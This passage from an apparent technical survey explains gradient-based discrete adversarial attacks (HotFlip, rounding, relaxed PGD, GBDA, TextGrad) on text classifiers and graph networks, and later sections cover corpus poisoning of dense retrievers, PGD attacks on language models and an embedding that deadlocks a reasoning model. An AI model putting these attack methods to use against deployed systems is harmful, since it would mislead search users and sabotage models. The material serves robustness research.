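The published paper and the dissertation score the flips in step 3 differently. In the paper, a sequence's score is the sum of the estimated gains of its flips, each computed from the gradient at the time of that flip. The dissertation instead adds the estimated gain of the next flip to the actual loss of the text so far. This needs no extra computation, because the forward pass has already computed that loss, and it keeps estimation errors from accumulating over several flips.

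Either way, the search needs about br forward passes and br backward passes. An exact search with the same beam measures the loss after every possible flip of every text, which takes on the order of brL|V| forward passes. With a beam width of 10, five flips, 63 positions and 38 symbols, HotFlip needs 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while the exact search needs 10 × 5 × 63 × 38 = 119,700 forward passes. The number of passes HotFlip needs does not depend on the size of the alphabet, although the attacker still has to sort the gains.

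Ebrahimi timed both searches on news texts that averaged 44 characters, with an alphabet of 80 symbols. Because its estimates are rougher, the gradient search used a beam width of 10, while the exact search used 5. Both fooled the classifier on every text.

| Flips needed | Exact search: share of texts | Exact search: seconds | Gradient search: share of texts | Gradient search: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
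| 1 | 59% | 10.3 | 34% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 29% | 70.2 | 29% | 0.93 |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 | 37% | 2.7 |

The gradient search was 90 times faster than the exact search on average but needed about one more flip per text. Also cutting its beam width to 5 made it 400 times faster, but it then failed on a few texts. An attacker who must minimize the number of edits might therefore still prefer the exact search for short inputs. The exact search would be far too slow for adversarial training.

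### How rounding relates to HotFlip

HotFlip and nearest-symbol rounding look like different methods, but under L2 distance there is an exact relation between them. Suppose that a position holds a, and that the attacker takes one gradient step of size α from its embedding, to v = e_a + αg. Rounding picks the symbol k whose embedding is closest to v. Writing d for e_k − e_a, the squared distance from v to e_k is

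‖d − αg‖² = ‖d‖² − 2α (d · g) + α²‖g‖².

The last term is the same for every symbol, so it does not affect the choice. Dividing the rest by −2α turns the smallest distance into the largest value of

d · g − ‖d‖² / (2α).

The first term is HotFlip's estimated gain. Rounding therefore picks the symbol with the highest gain after subtracting a penalty for its distance from the old symbol, and this penalty shrinks as α grows. Keeping the old symbol a gives a score of 0, since both terms are zero. Another symbol can replace it only if its gain is positive and α is greater than ‖d‖² divided by twice the gain.

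When α is small, the penalty outweighs every gain, so rounding keeps the old symbol. When α is very large, the penalty almost disappears, and rounding picks the same symbol as HotFlip at every position where some flip has a positive gain. Between these extremes, rounding can pick a nearby symbol over a more distant one with a larger gain. For example, suppose the symbols p, q and r have the one-dimensional embeddings 0, 1 and 3, the position holds p, and the gradient is 1. The gains are 1 for q and 3 for r, so HotFlip picks r. Rounding keeps p for α below 0.5, picks q for α between 0.5 and 2, and picks r only for α above 2.

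In the toy detector, b has a gain of 1 and lies at a distance of 1 from a, so its score is 1 − 1/(2α). This is positive when α exceeds 0.5. With α = 0.4 the score is −0.25 and "aa" stays as it is. With α = 1 the score is 0.5 at both positions, and the name becomes "bb". The letter c has no gain and never wins. (With cross-entropy as the loss, the gradient is smaller and the threshold rises to about 1.25.)

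The relation helps to explain PGD and Carlini-Wagner, although neither takes a single plain gradient step. L2 PGD divides the gradient by its length, which only rescales α by the same factor at every position. If it takes several steps without reaching its budget, the total change is a weighted sum of the gradients along the way, which replaces αg in the formula. L-infinity PGD replaces g with its signs, so the first term is no longer HotFlip's gain, and the two methods may rank the symbols differently even when the steps are large. The formula does not hold for cosine or L-infinity rounding.

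For Carlini-Wagner on a two-class detector, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives δ = −(c/2)∇f, with the gradient taken at the altered point, as long as the margin has not reached its floor. So c/2 corresponds to α. At low confidence the margin soon reaches its floor, so Carlini-Wagner acts like rounding with a small α and tends to keep the old symbols.

The same trade-off between gain and distance appears in work on random sampling. *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and Liu, 2022) takes a method for continuous variables, which follows the gradient and adds random noise, and restricts it to a finite set of values. At each position, the sampler scores every value by half its estimated gain minus its squared distance over 2α, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient step is α/2, so after rescaling this score is half the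 rounding score above. The sampler then draws a value at random from these probabilities, whereas rounding always takes the one with the highest score. It can change every position in parallel using one gradient.

They also give a simple case in which such a gradient is useless. A variable can be −1 or 1, and the function that sets its probability follows a sine curve with its trough at −1 and its peak at 1. The slope is zero at both points, so the gradient doesn't show that one value is more likely. HotFlip would also fail on a loss with this shape, since every gain it estimates would be zero.

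### Why the number of flips still matters

Even with a very large α, rounding differs from HotFlip because it replaces, all at once, every symbol for which some other symbol has a positive gain, with all gains computed from the gradient at the original text. HotFlip changes one symbol and then computes the gradient again.

In the toy detector this affects only the number of changes, since "ba" and "bb" both pass. When symbols interact, it can also affect whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the detector's score is instead 0.4 − x₁ − x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the first coordinates of the two letters. The names "aa" and "bb" both score 0.4, while "ab" and "ba" score −0.6. At "aa", the gradient is the same as before, so rounding a large step gives "bb", which the detector flags. HotFlip changes one letter, and the resulting name passes. Recomputing the gradient after that change would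 give the second flip a gain of −1.

PGD also recomputes its gradient, but at points between the embeddings rather than at valid names, so its repeated steps do not give it the same protection.

The distance penalty is still somewhat useful, however, because it steers rounding towards nearby symbols, for which the gradient's estimate is more likely to hold. HotFlip compares symbols by estimated gain alone, regardless of distance, and relies on the new forward pass after each flip to detect mistakes.

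### The original test on news articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of short news items in four classes of equal size: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. AG's News has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, and they attacked a tenth of the test set. The classifier represents each character by 25 numbers. A convolutional network combines the characters of a word into one vector, and a recurrent network processes the word vectors in order.

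The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters by flips, insertions or deletions. An edit could not produce another word in the classifier's vocabulary, because that would be more likely to change the meaning. The attack succeeded if the classifier chose a wrong class with confidence at or above a set threshold. Even with a threshold of 0.9, HotFlip with beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially at high thresholds.

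The attack usually changed far fewer characters than its limit allowed. At a required confidence of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. The dissertation reports 4.1% at that confidence and 5.28% at 0.9. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one.

The dissertation also tests how much of this success comes from the gradient. The same number of random changes fooled the classifier on only 2.7% of the items at a confidence of 0.5. Beam search with random numbers in place of the gradient raised this to 6.2%. The search and the classifier's fragility therefore explain little of HotFlip's success. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not run PGD or Carlini-Wagner with rounding on these texts, so HotFlip cannot be ranked against them from this test.

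Single-character edits can fool the classifier partly because it builds word vectors from characters. After "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest words to the new vector included "moral" and "coral", and "local" was no longer among the top five. Changing "Alps" to "llps" moved its vector near "lips" and "laps". A classifier that looks up whole words would treat both misspellings as unknown, whereas one that reads characters computes a vector for any string. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that this makes the character-based classifier easier to disturb with small edits. HotFlip can also replace whole words, but the attacker then has to preserve the meaning.

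The edits depend heavily on the classifier they were made for. Ebrahimi took successful adversarial examples made only with flips and gave them to a second character-based network with a different design. The second network misclassified 12.20% of them, compared with 9.63% after the same number of random flips and 9.07% with no changes.

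## Optimising the probability of each change, and tests on graphs with a fixed number of edits

HotFlip chooses one flip at a time, whereas relaxed attacks consider all the possible changes together. They replace the yes-or-no choice of each change with a number between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability of that change. PGD can adjust these numbers because they can vary smoothly. The attacker then picks actual changes, often by drawing several sets at random and keeping the best one.

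### Choosing which edges to flip

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In a citation graph, for example, each node is a document and each edge is a citation. The network predicts a document's subject from its words and those of the documents linked to it. The attacker adds or removes edges, without changing the words, to make the network misclassify as many documents as possible.

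A graph with N nodes has n = N(N − 1)/2 pairs of nodes. Xu and colleagues give each pair a variable s_i, which is 1 if the attacker flips the edge between those nodes and 0 otherwise. Flipping means adding an edge that is absent or removing one that is present. With a budget of ε flips, the attacker's problem is to

minimise Σ f_v(s) over the nodes v, subject to Σ s_i ≤ ε and every s_i being 0 or 1.

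The function f_v falls as the network's prediction for node v gets worse. It can be the Carlini-Wagner loss or the negative of the cross-entropy.

A graph of 20,000 nodes has about 200 million pairs of nodes, so the attacker cannot try every set of flips. Xu and colleagues therefore let each s_i take any value from 0 to 1. The network can still process a graph with fractional edges. If s_i = 0.3, a missing edge counts as 0.3 of an edge and an existing edge counts as 0.7.

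PGD then runs much as it does on images, except that the projection must keep every number between 0 and 1 and their total within ε. If a_i are the values after the gradient step, it works as follows:

1. Clip each a_i to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is at most ε, stop.
2. Otherwise, find the number μ for which subtracting μ from every a_i, and then clipping, gives a total of exactly ε.

Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection. The total falls as μ rises. Every entry clips to 1 when μ is the smallest a_i minus 1, and to 0 when μ is the largest a_i, so the right value lies between these two. The attacker tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval that contains the right value, and repeats.

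Suppose three edges have the values (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) and the budget is one flip. Clipping changes nothing, and the total of 1.6 exceeds the budget. Bisection then searches between −0.9 and 0.9 for μ, the amount to subtract from every value before clipping. The midpoint 0 gives a total of 1.6 again, 0.45 gives 0.6, and 0.225 gives 1.05. The search converges to μ = 0.25, which gives the projected values (0.65, 0.35, 0). Twenty halvings narrow the interval to less than two millionths. Because the same μ is subtracted from every value, edges compete for the budget, and those with little effect on the loss drop to zero.

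### Turning the probabilities into edges

After the last step, Xu and colleagues treat each s_i as the probability of flipping edge i. They draw 20 random sets of flips, discard any with more than ε flips, and keep the set that does the most damage to the real graph. A set can exceed ε because the projection limits only the expected number of flips. But if ε is a whole number, each set has at least a 50% chance of staying within it, so having to discard all 20 should be very rare.

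Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replace the first draw with the ε edges with the highest probabilities. This set is never over budget, so the attack always returns an answer. They also intended the change to strengthen the attack, although they note that it may introduce a bias.

The toy detector shows why random draws help. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities of changing each letter of "aa" to b, with a budget of one change. The relaxed score is 0.4 − s₁ − s₂. Both letters have the same gradient, so PGD started from equal values ends at (0.5, 0.5). Half the time, a draw from these probabilities changes exactly one letter. The result is "ba" or "ab", and both pass. The chance that none of the 20 draws gives either string is about one in a million.

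For a name of ten a's, each letter ends the optimisation with a 0.1 probability of being changed. A draw then changes exactly one letter 39% of the time, and about one attack in 18,000 has no such draw among its 20. Nearest-symbol rounding after L2 PGD could only change all ten letters at once.

The draws cannot help if the relaxed solution depends on fractional changes. Suppose the score is instead 0.2 − s₁s₂ and the budget is still one change. At (0.5, 0.5) the relaxed score is −0.05, which passes. But "aa", "ba" and "ab" all score 0.2, and "bb" needs two changes, so no allowed name can reproduce the solution PGD found. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues recommend monitoring this gap between the relaxed solution and the real one.

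### PGD over token probabilities

Unlike an edge, which has only two states, a position in a text can hold any token in the vocabulary. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) relax the one-hot matrix S. Each row becomes a list of probabilities, one per token, and the corresponding row of Z = SE becomes a weighted average of token embeddings. They designed the method for language models, but it also applies to classifiers.

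A gradient step can leave a row with negative entries or entries that don't sum to 1. The simplex projection replaces the row with the nearest valid list of probabilities. It works like the projection for edges, except that the total must be exactly 1. For example, it turns (0.9, 0.5, −0.1) into (0.7, 0.3, 0) by subtracting 0.2 from each entry and setting the negative result to zero. The projection tends to give most tokens a probability of zero. In one run with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, only about ten per position kept a non-zero probability.

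Even a mixture of ten tokens may still behave unlike any one of them, so a second projection limits how evenly the probability can spread. The spread is measured by the Gini index, 1 − Σ p_j², which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 − 1/k when k tokens share it equally. If the index is too high, the projection moves the row away from the equal mixture of its remaining tokens. For example, to reduce the index from 0.42 to 0.32, it moves the row (0.7, 0.3, 0) to (0.8, 0.2, 0). The result may need another simplex projection, which can undo part of the effect, but repeating the two projections over many steps eventually brings the index down to the target.

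After every step, the attack builds an actual text from the most probable token at each position, runs the model on it, and keeps the best text found so far. The method can also change the length of the text by giving each position a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much attention it receives. At 0, the token is effectively absent.

### GBDA: optimising a distribution of texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents GBDA, an attack that avoids the projections. GBDA stores an unrestricted score Θ_ij for each token j at each position i, and a softmax always turns these scores into valid probabilities. The attack seeks to minimise the average loss over texts drawn from these probabilities.

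The difficulty is that drawing a token is a jump. A tiny change in the scores usually leaves the drawn token the same, so the gradient gives no direction. GBDA uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth substitute for the draw. It adds random noise g_ij to each score and computes

π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T).

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so picking the token with the highest noisy score is the same as drawing from the original probabilities. The formula replaces this hard choice with a softmax, so the gradient can pass through it. The temperature T controls how close the result is to a single token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at T = 1, but the first gets more than 99.99% at T = 0.1.

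A low temperature makes each sample nearly one-hot but does not make the underlying distribution more concentrated, so successive samples can still favour different tokens. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues say their own method differs in this respect because it directly limits the spread of the probabilities.

GBDA minimises the Carlini-Wagner loss plus two penalties, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for text whose meaning differs from the original. Its objective is closer to that of the full Carlini-Wagner attack than to that of PGD, because it penalises change instead of setting a budget, and it does not fix the number of edits. Unlike the full Carlini-Wagner attack, it measures change by fluency and meaning and does not search for the smallest change.

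GBDA starts near the original text. At each position, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and every other token with a score of 0. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. GBDA takes 100 optimisation steps with ten samples each, then draws up to 100 actual texts and stops at the first one the model misclassifies. The attack brought most of the classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested below 10% accuracy.

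The tokens an attacker chooses can also change when they are converted to text and the classifier tokenises that text. Guo and colleagues give the example of "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy", a word the classifier splits into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed in this way, and the texts generally still fooled the model. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after retokenising the text. An attacker could also keep sampling until the text gives the same tokens back. Checking the retokenised text is necessary for any attack that chooses tokens, including PGD over token probabilities.

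### TextGrad: choosing the position and the token together

GBDA can change any token, so it has no separate variable for where to make an edit. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses two sets of variables: z_i, the probability of changing position i, and u_ij, the probability of using candidate j if that position changes. The z_i must add up to at most k, the edit budget, and the u_ij at each position must add up to 1. TextGrad applies Xu and colleagues' projection to the z_i and a simplex projection to the u_ij.

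A language model proposes the candidates in a single forward pass over the original text. TextGrad then filters out antonyms and word fragments, and changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

Xu and colleagues compute gradients on a graph with fractional edges, but TextGrad computes them on actual texts. Before each update, it draws 20 choices of positions and tokens and computes the gradient for each resulting text. It then updates the probabilities with the average gradient, as if the draw had been a smooth operation. This avoids evaluating the classifier on mixtures of tokens, but requires 20 forward and backward passes per step. Hou and colleagues found that removing the random draws lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 14 percentage points.

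TextGrad uses the Carlini-Wagner loss and a penalty for unnatural text. Hou and colleagues chose this loss because it becomes zero as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so that only the penalty affects the update from then on. With cross-entropy, the attack would keep trying to make the classifier more confident in its mistake, even if this made the text less natural.

After 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 texts and keeps those that fool the classifier. If there are several, it returns the most natural one, as measured by the language model GPT-2. If there are none, it restarts from different probabilities, up to ten times.

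### A test with 5% of edges changed

Xu and colleagues tested their attack on Cora and Citeseer, two standard graphs of linked documents. The target was a graph convolutional network (GCN), trained on 140 labelled documents for Cora and 120 for Citeseer. The attacker could flip a number of edges equal to 5% of those in the original graph. Each result is the average over five splits into training and test sets, each with 1,000 test documents.

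| Attack | Cora: misclassified | Citeseer: misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD with Carlini-Wagner loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE is a simple rule that removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. Meta-Self is designed for networks that will be retrained on the altered graph, rather than fixed ones. The greedy attack is a version of Meta-Self without the retraining. It is the closest of these to HotFlip, since it uses gradients to choose actual flips one at a time.

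PGD with cross-entropy caused 2.8 percentage points more errors than the greedy attack on Cora and 1.4 more on Citeseer, with the same budget. Part of this lead may come from choosing the best of 20 draws, whereas a greedy search produces a single answer. Larger budgets raised the error rate on Cora further, to 32.7% with 10% of the edges flipped and 40.2% with 20%.

The last two rows of the table both use PGD, with the same relaxed variables, budget, projection and random draws, and differ only in the loss. They do not compare PGD with the full Carlini-Wagner attack. A full Carlini-Wagner attack on edges might minimise Σ s_i + c · f(s) and search for a suitable c, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

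Even as a comparison of losses, the result is close. Cross-entropy leads by 0.2 points on Cora, where the standard deviation of the Carlini-Wagner result is 0.4. The Carlini-Wagner loss leads by 1.1 points on Citeseer, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When Xu and colleagues tried both losses in an attack that anticipates retraining, cross-entropy was again ahead on Cora, by 26.4% to 26.0%, and the Carlini-Wagner loss on Citeseer, by 34.7% to 34.1%. The better loss may therefore depend on the graph, but neither has a large advantage here.

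### Why the loss matters more when many nodes share a budget

An attacker who alters one domain name or review has a separate budget of edits for that input. In Xu and colleagues' test, 1,000 test documents shared one budget, so the loss also determines which documents the attacker targets. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues argue that both standard losses distribute the budget badly.

We can see this from how strongly each loss responds to a small change in the true class's logit. Suppose there are two classes, and consider three documents that differ in how far the true class's logit is ahead of the other one:

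| Lead of the true class | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner loss, κ = 0 | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (confidently correct) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 (barely correct) | 0.38 | 1 | 0.79 |
| −3 (already wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy responds most to the document that the network already misclassifies, where another edge flip cannot add an error. The Carlini-Wagner loss gives no weight to that document but equal weight to the other two, so the attack can waste flips on a document that the budget is too small to change. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues propose the tanh margin, which applies the hyperbolic tangent to the strongest wrong class's lead over the correct class. It responds most to documents near the boundary between classes.

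The zero in the Carlini-Wagner column can also make PGD oscillate. Once a document is misclassified, the gradient stops raising the probabilities of the edges responsible for the error, but the projection still subtracts μ from them at every step because other edges are competing for the budget. After a few steps the document can become correctly classified again, and the cycle repeats. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues observed this oscillation. A positive κ should reduce it, since the gradient then continues until the wrong class has a lead. The tanh margin has a similar effect because its gradient never reaches exactly zero.

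They also tested masked cross-entropy, which averages cross-entropy over only the correctly classified documents. These are the accuracies of an ordinary GCN on Cora ML, a version of the Cora graph. The network was 82.7% accurate before the attack. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Greedy, 5% of edges | PGD, 5% of edges | Greedy, 10% of edges | PGD, 10% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
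| Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 76.7% | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 75.7% | 78.4% | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3% | 76.0% | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 71.7% | 72.6% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

The Carlini-Wagner loss is more effective than cross-entropy in the greedy attack but less effective in PGD, which fits the explanation of the oscillation. A greedy attack does not usually undo a flip, so a zero gradient for misclassified documents does not weaken it. On Citeseer, the two losses were about equally strong under PGD at 5% of edges, and cross-entropy was about one point stronger at 10%. This does not reproduce the advantage that Xu and colleagues found for the Carlini-Wagner loss on Citeseer, but the two definitions of the loss differ slightly, since Xu and colleagues take the margin between class probabilities and Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues take it between logits.

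The loss also affects whether PGD or the greedy attack is stronger. With cross-entropy, PGD is slightly stronger, as in Xu and colleagues' test. If each attack uses its best loss, the greedy attack is slightly stronger, by 1.3 points at 5% of edges and 2.1 points at 10%. Switching from cross-entropy to masked cross-entropy raises the greedy attack's damage at 10% from 9.1 points to 18.6. The loss therefore seems to matter more on this graph than the relaxation.

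Relaxing every possible edge also takes a lot of memory. PGD needs around 20 GB on PubMed, a graph of 19,717 documents. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues reduce this by optimising a random block of possible edges at a time, keeping the edges that gain probability and replacing the others with new random ones. On Cora ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, this version reduced the GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, slightly better than ordinary PGD and almost equal to the best greedy attack. It also works on a graph of 2.4 million products, where changing about 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 60%.

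More recently, *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses PGD to choose edges without a classification loss. It starts from how far an edge change moves the network's output vectors on average. The paper first considers a single linear filter, a matrix that mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. If E is the difference between the filters before and after the change, and K is the matrix of average products between the nodes' features, the expected squared change in the output is the trace of EKEᵀ.

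For example, suppose the change makes a node read its information from neighbour 2 instead of neighbour 1. The expected squared change is K₁₁ + K₂₂ − 2K₁₂. If both neighbours' features have an average square of 1, this is 0 when the features are always equal and 2 when their average product is 0, so the same edge change can be harmless or damaging depending on the data. The formula is exact for a linear filter, but Zhang and colleagues can give only an upper bound for a network with several layers. Their attack, Prob-PGD, builds on this analysis. They report that it moves the outputs further on average than earlier methods and causes larger drops in classification performance.

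## How reliable gradients and rounding are

The attacks described so far rest on two approximations. HotFlip approximates the loss as linear between symbols, and embedding-space attacks rely on the nearest symbol having much the same effect as the vector they found. Several groups have directly measured how accurate one or the other is, mostly in document retrievers or language models. Their percentages may not hold for classifiers, but the sources of error are the same.

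### How often the gradient finds the best replacement

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) attacks dense retrievers, the part of a search system that turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. The attacker writes a 30-token passage and adds it to the collection, aiming for it to come up for as many queries as possible. The loss is minus the average dot product between the passage and a set of training queries, which the attacker lowers by replacing one token at a time.

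Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of the possible replacements with their ranking by true loss. The gradient ranked the best replacement first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, 9% is about 2,700 times better than chance. An attacker who always made the top-ranked swap would still usually miss the best one, but it is unclear how much this would weaken the attack, because ranks don't show how much the losses differ. The tenth-best replacement may lower the loss almost as much as the best.

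A second comparison measures how much computing time the gradient saves. At a randomly chosen position, the attacker selects a set of candidate swaps, measures the true loss of each, and makes the best one. Choosing 30 candidates by gradient worked as well as choosing 900 at random, so the gradient reduced the number of loss evaluations by a factor of 30.

*ADAPT* (2026) reports less favourable results for feature visualisation, the search for a text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. One method it examines, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses HotFlip's estimate to propose swaps and then measures their true loss. The swaps that improved the text were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranking, so higher-ranked swaps were hardly more likely to be improvements. GCG normally draws its candidates from near the top of the ranking, which would reconcile this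 finding with Su and colleagues' result, because the gradient can pick out a promising few hundred tokens from tens of thousands and still order those few hundred badly.

### Checking a shortlist against the true loss

If the gradient is better at filtering candidates than at ranking them, an attacker should use it to make a shortlist, then run the model on each candidate to choose the best. The version of HotFlip that Su and colleagues used as their baseline already does this, but at one position at a time. It picks a position at random, takes the 150 tokens with the best estimates there, runs the model with each, and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. The random choice of position comes from an earlier attack on retrievers, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues compared flips at every position.

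Su and colleagues' own method, Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD), spends the same 150 evaluations differently:

1. At each of the 30 positions, take the five tokens with the best estimates.
2. Run the model on all 150 resulting passages.
3. If the best of them lowers the loss, make that swap and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, take the next five tokens at each position, ranked sixth to tenth, and continue down the list until some swap helps.

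The last step prevents a failure that can occur in the baseline. If none of the 150 candidates at any position lowers the loss, the baseline keeps picking random positions and testing the same candidates until it runs out of steps.

In more than 85% of 400 trials on one retriever, AGGD's shortlists contained the best candidate found by any of the methods, compared with less than 13% for HotFlip's. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of positions, since a single random position has only a 1 in 30 chance of being the one with the best swap.

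The effect on the finished attack was uneven. The table shows the percentage of test queries for which the planted passage appeared in the top 20 results from a collection of 10,000 passages. Natural Questions and MS MARCO are question sets, and "random" means a shortlist chosen without gradients.

| Retriever | Natural Questions: random | HotFlip | AGGD | MS MARCO: random | HotFlip | AGGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
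| Contriever | 80.2 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 66.9 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Contriever-MS | 32.5 | 58.4 | 63.5 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 31.0 | 65.7 | 80.9 | 49.4 | 76.2 | 93.6 |
| DPR-mul | 3.7 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 12.8 |
| DPR-nq | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

On ANCE, AGGD beat HotFlip by 15 and 17 percentage points. Elsewhere it led by at most five points, often less than the variation between runs, and on DPR-nq with MS MARCO it did slightly worse. When Su and colleagues substituted AGGD for HotFlip in an attack that plants false answers for language models, the results ranged from two points worse to five points better.

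In the random column, an attacker that used no gradient reached 80% of the Natural Questions queries against Contriever, while even the best method reached only 2.2% against DPR-nq. The retriever's vulnerability therefore affected the result far more than the quality of the shortlist did.

### What this means for classifiers

The 9% and 58% figures depend on the number of options. Ranking in the top ten is much harder among 30,000 tokens than among the 37 other symbols at one position of a domain name. Such a name has only 2,331 possible flips, so an attacker choosing a single flip could even skip the gradient and measure them all. Su and colleagues' attacker may rewrite the whole passage over 2,000 steps and always benefits from a lower loss, while an attacker of a classifier is often limited to a few edits and can stop as soon as the label changes. Ranking errors matter less for the classifier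 attack because a good enough flip will do, but each wasted flip uses up one of the allowed edits.

Ebrahimi's timing test on news texts gives a rough measure of gradient reliability for a character-based classifier. The exact search succeeded with one flip on 59% of the texts and the gradient search on 34%, so the gradient search found a successful single flip for about 58% of the texts that had one. (Su and colleagues' 58% measures something different, so the match is a coincidence.) On the rest of those texts, the gradient search succeeded with more edits, so its poor ranking of flips did not lower the success rate.

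The reliability of gradients also depends on the model, and a developer can deliberately reduce it. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) alters sentiment classifiers so that their gradients exaggerate the importance of irrelevant words. In one version the emphasis is on the first word of the text, so HotFlip typically replaced that word first, to no effect, and needed one more flip than usual. In another version the emphasis is on stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and HotFlip tried to replace all of them before the words that mattered. An evaluator who ran HotFlip with a budget of a few flips might conclude that this classifier was robust. Measuring the true loss after each of a varied shortlist of swaps would expose the problem, because the altered gradient distorts only the estimated losses.

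### How far apart the symbols are

Rounding divides embedding space into cells, one for each symbol, and every vector in a cell rounds to that symbol. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) describes this for networks that turn an image into a sequence of codes. A small shift changes a code only if the vector was near the edge of its cell. An image can produce a vector anywhere in a cell, including right beside an edge, but in an attack on text every vector starts exactly on a symbol's embedding, where the nearest edge is half as far away as the nearest other embedding.

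*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports those distances for BERT-tiny, measured in L-infinity. The half-distance rule holds for rounding in both L-infinity and L2, so a change must exceed the size in the last column before rounding can alter the token.

| Tokens in order of isolation | Distance to nearest token | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Closest pair | 0.030 | 0.015 |
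| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Median | 0.106 | 0.053 |
| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 0.067 |

An L-infinity budget below 0.015 cannot change any token in this model. A budget of 0.036 can change only one token in ten, but a budget of 0.067, less than twice as large, can change nearly every token in the vocabulary. Two tests of PGD with fairly similar budgets could therefore give very different results after rounding.

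Exceeding the threshold makes a change of token possible but far from certain. A single sign step of size ε moves all 128 coordinates of a BERT-tiny embedding by ε, which puts the vector at an L-infinity distance of ε from its old token. L-infinity rounding picks a different token only if that token is closer. In every coordinate, it must differ from the old token in the direction of the step, and by less than 2ε. If the signs were random, the directions for a given token would all match with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens would almost certainly contain no such token. L2 rounding is less strict because movement towards a token in some coordinates can make up for movement away from it in others.

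These distances apply to one small model, and embeddings in other models have different scales. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested rounding directly on Llama 3.2 3B, a much larger language model, in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*. They took a single PGD step on the embeddings with an L2 budget of 0.1 for the whole text, then replaced each vector with the nearest token by cosine distance. In all six tasks they tested, four of them classification, the embeddings moved but no token changed.

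The tokens were not close to changing either. Even in the closest case, a moved vector's cosine similarity to its original token was 0.073 higher than its similarity to any other token. The average shift per token ranged from 0.0075 on short tweets to 0.0013 on news articles, because longer texts spread the same budget over more tokens.

In a separate test, PGD on the embeddings reduced the same language model's average score on the six tasks from 53.15 to 32.34. If PGD's changes were as small as those in the rounding test, they lowered the score without corresponding to any change in the text. This is an inference, because Liu and colleagues did not combine the two tests.

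### When a larger change does not survive either

Rounding can undo an attack even when the perturbation budget is unlimited. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised one embedding with no distance limit and placed it before a problem so that a reasoning model would keep reasoning without ever answering. On 50 maths problems, the model ran to the 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without the embedding. Rounding the embedding to the nearest token in L2 distance returned the attack loss to about its level before optimisation.

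They then tested whether the embedding was too sensitive to small changes. They optimised two embeddings from different random starts and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss stayed low near both ends, so small changes did no harm, but after rounding it was high along the entire line. The rounding error was larger than the embedding could tolerate.

Next they tried to increase that tolerance by adding random noise during the optimisation. The optimisation still converged with noise ten times as large as the standard deviation of the entries in the model's ordinary token embeddings, which is about 0.02, but rounding still made the attack fail. Rounding every 300 steps and then continuing did not help, because the loss recovered after each rounding but jumped by about as much at the next. L1 and cosine distances also failed.

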